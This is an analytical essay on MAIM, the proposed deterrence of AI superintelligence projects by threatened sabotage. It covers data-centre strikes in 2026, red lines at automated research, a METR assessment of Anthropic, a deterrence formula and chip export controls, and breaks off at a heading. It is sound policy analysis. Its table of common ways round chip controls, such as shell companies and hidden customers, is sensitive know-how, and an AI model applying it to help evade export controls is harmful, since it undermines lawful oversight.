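Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, and they recommend ways to strengthen it. A reader could accept the claim but reject the recommendations, or vice versa.

*Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks, and compares its analysis to that of Cold War analysts who studied mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But it is inconsistent about whether the standoff it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) exists yet. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the strategic picture, while an appendix calls it a dynamic that "may soon exist".

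The evidence supports only part of the description. Data centres are vulnerable, and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to spy on them. But deterrence exists only if developers are holding back because they expect sabotage, and there is little sign of that. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write in AI Frontiers that most frontier AI companies are planning for fully automated research, and the Chinese company Zhipu has announced a similar aim. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat a standoff based on sabotage as one of four possible futures, and think the present looks more like another, in which governments regulate private AI companies lightly. The description could still come true, because states may start making threats once they believe that superintelligence is close.

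To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain their escalation ladders to one another, build large data centres far from cities, stop chip smuggling, and distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They also want states to remain vulnerable, and suggest an understanding not to fortify AI data centres, modelled on the 1972 limits on missile defences.

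This advice conflicts with the usual goal of making AI companies as secure as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to stop well-funded terrorists, but not enough to stop the most capable states when they make a laboratory a top priority. Barnett and Scher point out that a sabotage standoff largely requires this middle level of security, because rival governments must be able to monitor and disrupt each other's projects. This level would be hard to maintain, because a company cannot build defenses that only foreign intelligence services can breach, and AI is giving criminals some of the abilities that only those services used to have.

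Even proponents of MAIM do not expect it to last for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections. Countries could then proceed slowly with automated AI research, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits.

### How much delay sabotage buys

How long a delay a saboteur needs depends on what it fears. If it fears falling behind, it only has to delay its rival by the length of the rival's lead. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the leading public models in December 2026, so an attack that delayed American companies by four months could eliminate their lead. If the saboteur fears that someone will lose control of superintelligence, a delay of a few months helps only if researchers use it to make AI safer, and nobody knows how long that would take.

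Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has a large advantage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool the site, and could hardly expand it if the next model needed ten times as many chips. A rival could also sabotage it during construction, or recruit an insider later.

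The largest American companies already spend so much on AI that cost alone would not rule out burial. The extra years it would take are a bigger obstacle for a country that wants to be first. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Even a threat that no one carries out would slow a developer that took it seriously, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

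MIRI thinks that sabotage would probably only slow a project down. Developers monitor a model closely and save copies as they train it, so they can go back to one from before the attack. Suppose a company saves its model every day. If it notices an attack immediately, it loses a day of training plus the time needed for repairs. If someone subtly corrupts the model and the company takes six weeks to notice, it loses six weeks. The most damaging attack of this kind would be one the company never discovers, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind when they describe training that ends in a disappointing model.

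Destroying hardware does more lasting harm, because a company cannot restore a burnt-out chip from a backup. But the attacker has to reach enough of the chips. MIRI cites Stuxnet, which probably affected roughly 11% of centrifuges. If a company lost the same share of its chips, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days on the rest. AI chips also come in different makes and belong to different organisations, and operators can cut the power when they notice an attack. Missiles would also have to hit enough of the hardware, and are far more likely to start a war.

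MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises in which players represent the United States and China. The two sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. The MIRI essay's author had never seen sabotage stop AI development in these games, even when players used physical strikes. This is weak evidence, as the author partly admits, because there were few games and the results depend on what the organisers assume sabotage can do.

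Simple arithmetic shows why the pattern is plausible. If a project needs 12 months of work and a rival attacks it every six months, undoing two months of work each time, the project finishes after 16 months. To stop it completely, the rival would have to undo at least six months of work with each attack. A saboteur therefore has to attack often or do a lot of damage each time, and the developer learns from every attack.

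The delay caused by sabotage may not be enough to deter a determined government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. A government that values winning highly enough may go ahead even if its programme has only a small chance of surviving sabotage. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on the top of the escalation ladder, where states threaten more than the AI project.

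Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that races regardless. They argue that threats aimed at the riskiest methods may push the rival towards safer ones, and that a rival reveals its intentions if it fortifies its projects and refuses to talk. They also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response. Slowing a rival and learning its intentions are reasonable benefits, but the original claim that no state will bid for dominance was much stronger.

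Sabotage will also become less effective at delaying AI projects as better algorithms and chips reduce the need for large data centres. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that threats of sabotage could work permanently. Developers are also learning to train a single model across many smaller data centres. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. A standoff that kept everyone at today's frontier would make this problem worse, because more and more developers could pass that frontier using buildings that satellites would not pick out. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may become less centralised, and suggest that AI systems could then inspect projects without revealing the projects' secrets.

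Hacking may stop working even sooner if leading AI companies get good enough at defending against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a project became very hard to hack or infiltrate, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have much more experience attacking nuclear programmes than AI projects. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, and supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began almost ten years later. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, which used a slower technical route. The raid may also have made Iraq more determined to get a bomb.

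Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor had a clearer result, since Syria does not appear to have tried again. The effect of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 was less certain. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated about two years. Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

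These attacks achieved most when a programme depended on a single reactor, and least when the country had its own experts and spare equipment. American and Chinese AI look more like Iran's programme, since both countries have many data centres and thousands of engineers. An attack would also lead developers to hide and disperse their work, as Iraq did. But AI companies depend on chips from very few factories, and China would find destroyed chips especially hard to replace. A two-year delay would also be far longer than any recent estimate of the gap between the two countries.

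Hendrycks and colleagues mention another case from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It decided not to, even though it was far stronger than China and feared the consequences of a Chinese bomb, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This case counts against their claim that states will always act to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous new capability.

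### Data centres under attack in 2026

Countries attacked data centres in two wars in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Fortune (2026) reports that an Iranian news agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected it. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles.

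The strikes did lasting damage to the sites but harmed most customers much less. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that six months later the Bahrain sites were effectively offline, and AWS could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or copies. Their recovery supports MIRI's argument about saved progress. However, a company in the middle of a huge training run would need spare chips as well as a copy of its model, and spare AI capacity is scarce.

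The attacks also encouraged the kind of fortification that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to give up. Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that by September the UAE was considering underground data centres.

Ukraine's attacks on Russia in October came closer to sabotage of a national AI effort. After Russia struck Ukrainian data centres, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian ones: three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, one to Sberbank and one to the social network VKontakte. Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) describes lasting problems with banking, ride-hailing and AI chatbots. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that the attacks appeared to target Russia's plans to develop AI.

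Estimates of the delay differ widely. Yandex kept three supercomputers in the data centres that Ukraine hit, all running on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing any ruined chips to take years. Eleven days later, Yandex said that all three were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places, and that it would keep using them to train language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

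Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage, but even by its own account the machines were still offline. If that account is true, the strikes may have set its training back by weeks or months instead of years, because the chips survived the attacks on the buildings. A frontier developer could not recover this way as easily, because the largest American sites have hundreds of thousands of AI chips, while the three Yandex machines had fewer than 4,000 in total when the company announced them in 2021.

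Neither war tested MAIM, because the countries were already fighting and nobody had offered to spare the data centres in return for a halt to AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Ukrainian strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be as much as three to five years behind. The strikes show that large data centres are easy to hit and that states will attack them in wartime, but they are little evidence of whether the United States or China would risk such an attack in peacetime.

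The Iranian strikes also show how little an attacker may know about its target. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the data centres it hit, so Iran could not have been confident of weakening either. A state trying to stop a particular AI project would need to know which buildings the project was running in. Otherwise, it would have to attack many data centres, including ones that banks and hospitals depend on.

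## Red lines, detection and the credibility of sabotage threats

A state that wants to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage has to know which project to attack and when, and the rival has to believe the state would attack. MIRI lists seven conditions for a deterrent threat to work, based partly on research by Michael Mazarr of RAND. The table shows MIRI's example of deterrence, American efforts to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

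| Part of the threat | Condition | Deterring an invasion of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | China cannot seize the island by force without attacking |
| Red line | The deterring state can see whether the rival has crossed it | Satellites would show an invasion fleet |
| Red line | The deterring state can tell the rival where it is | Washington has not promised to fight, but Beijing knows that an attack could mean war |
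| Credibility | The deterring state is able to carry out the threat | The United States and its allies have forces in the region |
| Credibility | It is willing to | Less certain, because China has nuclear weapons |
| The rival's calculation | The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Depends on how much Beijing wants the island |
| The rival's calculation | The rival responds to costs and benefits | Probably true |

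MIRI thinks that threats to sabotage AI do badly on most of these conditions, and worst on the red line.

### Where fully automated research begins

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making fully automated AI research a red line. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, and expects rivals would have months to notice and disrupt it. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish such automated research from the current practice of using AI to assist human researchers.

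AI takes over the work of a real laboratory gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a "salami slicing problem", after the tactic of taking something in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a fight. A rival's AI development has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable.

A rival could get most of the feared speed-up in AI research without crossing a red line drawn at full automation. Suppose that AI does its share of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. If it does 90%, research goes ten times as fast, though people still do a tenth of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues think a tenfold speed-up could be enough to fit a decade of progress into a year. Real research would speed up by less than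 these figures, because experiments take time however quickly AI designs them.

A government could instead draw its line at particular abilities. MIRI notes that an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names three critical ones: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The first has arguably arrived, since OpenAI rates its two Astra models "Critical" for hacking. There is no public sign that any government threatened to sabotage OpenAI over them. Developers also struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often extend its abilities after training. A company that only wanted a better programming model could accidentally cross the line by making a better AI researcher too.

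### What an evaluator inside Anthropic found

The best public evidence on how hard such a line is to locate comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had not reached fully automated research, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Its researchers did, however,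 describe "signs of life".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. A foreign government relying on published reports would therefore see METR's conclusions without much of the evidence for them.

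Spies might obtain the missing evidence, but it would not resolve the uncertainty. METR's staff saw the redacted material, and they and Anthropic's researchers still thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. A foreign government that stole the same documents would be at least as uncertain, and it could not ask the people who wrote them what they meant.

A rival could also rely on the wrong number. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated the company's overall acceleration at about 2 times. Estimates from the benchmark data alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. A spy who intercepted the polls could report that Anthropic had passed a tenfold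 speed-up, while one who saw only the lowest benchmark estimate could report almost no change.

There was even disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed a line it had set for itself. In August the company published a document stating that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two rival governments, with less data and more reason to distrust each other, would probably find it harder to agree.

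METR was trying to measure a rate of progress, which might be harder than a spy's task. A spy looking for full automation could watch for cruder signs, such as a company moving most of its chips from serving customers to running copies of a research model. But companies guard that information too. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe.

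### Watching from abroad

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch from outside a laboratory. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they are unreliable guides to progress, which also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less money than comparable American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, although American intelligence agencies had been following Chinese AI for years.

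Arnold sees three further problems. A breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it. AI development is spread over many companies, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some of them have several sites. And spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets, so the monitoring could cause a crisis. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to publish false information that made its AI look less capable than it was.

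Arnold thinks these difficulties are smaller for China, because security at American companies is lax and the Chinese state can watch its own citizens closely for foreign spies. Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models helps the United States somewhat, but only with the models they choose to publish.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested secretly in Kazakhstan in 1949. American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters in the following weeks. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. A superintelligent AI would release nothing comparable into the air, and researchers might take some time to agree that they had built one.

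A government may lose its chance to stop a rival's bid for dominance if it fails to detect it, or start a needless conflict if it mistakes an ordinary cloud computing project for such a bid. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid, and that intelligence agencies would notice 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 32% of their alarms would be real. If the agencies demanded stronger evidence, they might cut false alarms to 1% of those years but catch only half of the real bids. About 72% of their alarms would then be real.

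Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of building superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. A frightened government might attack on weak evidence anyway, and agreed warnings and inspections would at least make this less likely. They also point out that watching a rival's AI and preparing attacks on it are ordinary work for intelligence agencies. Both points are fair, but publicly promising to sabotage dangerous projects puts a government under more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm.

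### Acting in time

Detecting that a rival has crossed a red line is useful only if there is still time to respond. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if progress is too fast, China may not notice in time to stop an American project, but if it is too slow, the American lead may never become decisive, in which case China would have no reason to attack.

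The escalation ladder makes the timing tighter. Suppose a government needs a month to confirm that its rival has crossed the line and two weeks to decide what to do. It then tries three steps of the ladder, giving the rival a month after each to back down. This takes four and a half months in total. That would be quick enough if superintelligence were a year away, but if it were six weeks away, the government would have no time left after deciding and would have to skip the milder steps.

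MIRI would draw the line earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or at concentrating enough of them in data centres to train frontier models. Large data centres are much easier to see than automated research, and a rival that crossed such a line would still be far from superintelligence. But countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. The leading companies also already have such data centres, so enforcing the line would mean making them shut down what they have built. That is compellence, which is harder to achieve than deterrence.

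Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states can use the threat of sabotage to get other governments to agree to inspections, which would make finer red lines possible. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to monitor those lines before it could enforce them. To get the inspections, it would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and the rival would probably treat this as blackmail.

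A comment defending the plan, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, offers a narrow way out of this circle by suggesting that a state could threaten any attempt to build a large underground data centre. Spies might well notice the construction, so the state could enforce that red line without inspections, then offer to relax it in exchange for inspections. The rival would still have to accept them, and it might prefer to hide its next site better.

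### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid by hacking. Laws that use vague words like "reasonable" still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as a threat to respond to "AGI", are too vague to work. They want governments to start with a rough line and clarify it in regular talks. If talks fail, the early steps of the escalation ladder can show the rival that it has gone too far.

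Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody outside NATO knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

These examples show that a state can be vague about its response. They are less helpful when it is also unclear what the rival has done. Russian pilots know when they have entered NATO airspace, and a blackout is obvious. With automated research, a developer may honestly believe that it has stayed behind the line while its rival thinks it has crossed it. Early sabotage would then look to the developer like an unprovoked attack. The power grid example is also doubtful evidence that the threat worked, since states may have left the grid alone for other reasons.

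The United States and China have had opportunities to clarify their red lines. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that AI was also among the topics for Xi's visit to the White House that September. There is no public sign that either government has told the other which AI projects it would sabotage. One drawback of stating a precise line is that the rival learns how far it can safely go. Accusing a rival of crossing the line might also reveal how the accuser knew.

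### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND think the threat of sabotage is not credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry. They fear that both governments would watch each other with near paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

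Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute the number of targets, because frontier AI depends on a few enormous sites and on fragile supply chains. They are probably right about a single project today, although one attack might cause only a short delay. The RAND objection becomes stronger as developers spread training over more buildings. The argument about hurrying applies mainly if superintelligence arrives suddenly, which Mazarr himself doubts.

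Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as visible attacks and retaliation that is very likely to succeed. They think most of these features are missing or doubtful in the case of sabotage threats. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence itself has worked without fully meeting its textbook assumptions, and that MAIM needs to last only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. A commenter on the article adds that some of the comparisons miss the point because they concern attacks by AI, while MAIM is about attacks on AI projects.

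Wildeford and Delaney's most damaging point is that a state can deter sabotage. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that risk before hacking an American AI project, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation. The comment defending MAIM calls such threats "effective hardening" and considers them a plausible but destabilising option.

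Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by citing the American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons as an example of successful deterrence. But if that threat does keep China from attacking the power grid, it should also make China hesitate before disabling American data centres or the power stations that supply them. China might still try covert sabotage, though that usually does less damage.

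In the Iranian case, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as a comparison, the United States showed it was willing to attack by bombing Iran. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) found in November that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its nuclear programme had not succeeded so far. China would be harder to coerce and more dangerous to attack than Iran, which is far weaker than the United States and has no nuclear weapons.

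Delaney observes that governments already treat hacking as normal but regard missile strikes on civilian AI projects as far beyond what is acceptable. Those attitudes may change, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the nuclear doctrine developed after people had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, and governments might need a similar shock to take superintelligence as seriously, by which time it could be too late to stop it.

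China could also rely on copying or stealing American models to stay close behind, which would prevent a decisive gap without an attack. Delaney doubts this would be enough, since China might lack the chips to compete even with the same models.

### Planning for an American intervention

CNAS considers the opposite case, in which the United States tries to stop China. It recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might halt a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which would inform their decision. CNAS describes three phases, in which a country is pursuing AGI, is on the cusp of it or has it, but warns that these may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved.

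An exercise could test whether American officials would be willing to carry out a sabotage threat, which a strategy paper cannot do. They would have to say how much evidence they needed, which targets they would attack and what they would do if China struck back. Judging by the RAND exercises, their answers would also depend on how the organisers described China's project. If officials could not agree to act even in a game, Washington should hesitate to make the threat in public.

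Beijing would probably take an American threat of sabotage more seriously if it learned that Washington had rehearsed the attack. But it might also conclude that an attack was coming whatever it did, and hide its most advanced work. Delaney recommends that those who favour MAIM draw up contingency plans, so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop a rival have more options. The plans would also make it easier to act on a false alarm.

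### How much certainty a threat needs

A threat that the rival believes can still fail if the rival wants the prize badly enough. Let *V* be the value of success to a state that is thinking of racing, and *S* the value of holding back. If it races, there is a chance *d* that sabotage stops it, in which case it loses *C*. It races if

(1 − *d*) × *V* − *d* × *C* > *S*

Moving everything that contains *d* to one side gives *V* − *S* > *d* × (*V* + *C*). The state is therefore deterred once the chance of being stopped reaches

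*d* = (*V* − *S*) / (*V* + *C*)

If a government values success at 10, holding back at 4 and being stopped at -2, the threat of sabotage deters it only when the probability of being stopped is above 6/12, or 0.5. If success is worth 100 and nothing else changes, the threshold is 96/102, or about 0.94, and at 1,000 it is above 0.99. When the stakes are existential, a government will race for even a small chance of success, so sabotage deters it only if it is almost certain to work. Very few military operations are that certain to succeed, and attacks that only slow a project down are much less likely to stop it.

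The deterring state can instead raise the cost of being stopped or the value of holding back. To bring the threshold back to 0.5 when success is worth 100, it would have to raise the cost from 2 to 92 or the value from 4 to 49. Raising the cost that much would take a threat far larger than the loss of some data centres, which is why MIRI expects MAIM to end up relying on punishment. The higher value would require a much better offer to the state that holds back, such as a share in the benefits of AI.

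The formula also covers Rehman and colleagues' objection that halting a programme is about as bad for a state as losing it to sabotage. If a state that races and gets stopped ends up no worse off than if it had held back, then −*C* equals *S* and the threshold is 1, meaning that only certain failure would deter it. In practice a failed race also wastes money and makes enemies, so the threshold would be somewhat lower.

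Fear of the rival can push the threshold even higher. If a government expects that holding back would let its rival win, *S* might be −50. With success worth 100 and a loss of 2 for being stopped, the formula gives about 1.47, which is impossible for a probability. The government would race even if it were certain to be stopped, because losing 2 is better than losing 50. A state that sabotages its rival while racing ahead therefore undermines its own threat. Delaney expects China to see this, and thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably agree to limit its own projects.

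A government that takes seriously the danger of losing control of superintelligence is far easier to deter than one that thinks only about dominance. Suppose that success would be worth 100 if the AI stayed under control, but there is a 30% chance that it would not, an outcome worth −200. The expected value of success is then only 10 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200), and the threshold falls from 0.94 back to 0.5. Delaney advises people on both sides of the debate about MAIM to make AI risks more salient to the American government, which would therefore also help a sabotage threat work.

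The formula assumes governments care only about average outcomes. MIRI notes that states often avoid risks, so a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a war might deter them even when racing has the better average outcome. But leaders who think they are about to lose may gamble, and domestic politics can make backing down look weak. MIRI also doubts that China or the United States is content with the status quo, since China wants to match or overtake the United States in technology and many Americans want AI to defend Western values against China.

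In the United States, private companies make most of the decisions about AI. A threat aimed at Washington has to persuade officials to restrain companies that may see the risks and rewards differently. MIRI suggests that officials might let the companies continue because they fear the country would lose its lead if they interfered.

### Putting a number on it

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to describe the future accurately, assuming that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. The estimate has three steps, each assuming that the earlier ones hold.

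| Step | Delaney's probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Chinese leaders may not take such predictions seriously, or may trust their nuclear weapons |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
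| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | Hawks may prevail, or Washington may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has a record of similar cases to check them against.

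Delaney's figure for the second step looks high, because it covers both the chance that China would attack a nuclear-armed rival and the chance that the attack would do enough damage. If there were a 60% chance of a serious attack and a 60% chance that it caused six months' delay, the probability of the step would be 36%, and the overall estimate would fall to about 15%. The last step, however, may be more likely than it looks. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so if China does attack, it probably has some reason to think that Washington will back down.

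Delaney also describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but the second step already includes a delay of that length. On Delaney's figures, the chance of that delay is at least 42% (0.7 × 0.6), whether or not the United States then backs down. Recent estimates put China at most about eight months behind, so a six-month delay could eliminate most or all of the American lead even if the United States refused to back down.

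The calculation also leaves out the outcome that supporters of deterrence want most, in which the United States decides not to race because it expects sabotage. China would then not need to attack, so the second step would fail even though the threat had worked. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not give it a probability. Including it would raise the estimate, though perhaps not by much while American companies plan for fully automated research and show little sign of holding back for fear of China.

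## Restricting rivals' access to AI chips

Threats of sabotage are least effective against a government that wants AI dominance badly enough to take almost any risk. Chip controls can slow even that government, because it still needs chips, however determined it is. But the controls work gradually, and only if they actually prevent the rival from getting chips.

### Why chips are easier to restrict than other inputs

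An AI developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Chips are easier to restrict than algorithms, which anyone can copy, or expertise, which researchers take with them when they change jobs. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and making it, shipping it and installing it in a building with enough electricity all leave records that a government can check.

Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special memory used alongside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features. The United States can restrict sales by the foreign companies too, because its export law covers foreign products made with American technology.

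Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that smuggles in a large stock has to keep smuggling in newer ones to stay competitive.

A government can intervene at six points between the design of a chip and its use, and a rival can look for a way around each one.

| Point in the chain | What a control must do | Common way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Limit the performance of chips that companies may sell to the rival | Sell a chip just below the limit |
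| Fabrication | Make factories refuse advanced orders from the rival's designers | Order through a company that hides the real customer |
| Memory | Stop sales of the fast memory that AI chips need | Stockpile it, or import it inside other products |
| Manufacturing equipment | Stop sales of machines, spare parts and maintenance | Buy machines for a permitted factory and use them elsewhere |
| Data centres | Keep chips with the buyer who declared them | Ship them onward through shell companies |
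| Cloud rental | Limit how much computing foreign data centres rent to the rival | Rent in small amounts, or through a firm with foreign owners |

Chip designers can respond to a performance limit by making products that comply with it, as Nvidia did for China. The first American controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined fast computing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had slower links but computed almost as fast as Nvidia's best chip. After new rules blocked the H800 a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which computed far more slowly but kept fast memory, so it still ran trained models well.

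Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, got around the controls on fabrication. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how Huawei evaded TSMC's weak checks on its customers' identities. This let Huawei build up a large stock of TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, this stock kept production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips going through 2024 and 2025.

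The United States responded by reversing the burden of proof. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance by showing that a designer trusted by the US government ordered it. Many designers have relied on a temporary trusted status, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended until 31 December 2026.

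Memory may now limit Huawei's AI chip production more than fabrication does. An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of this memory and of more chipmaking equipment. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers were importing cheap chips with the memory attached and could then remove the memory.

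Equipment controls have to cover indirect routes too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by a trade law firm, explains that in October 2023 the United States extended its equipment licensing requirements from China and Macau to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The United States also limits the help Americans may give to advanced Chinese factories, which matters because the machines need constant maintenance. Chinese factories have still made fairly advanced chips on older machines by repeating some printing steps, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

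### American rules in December 2026

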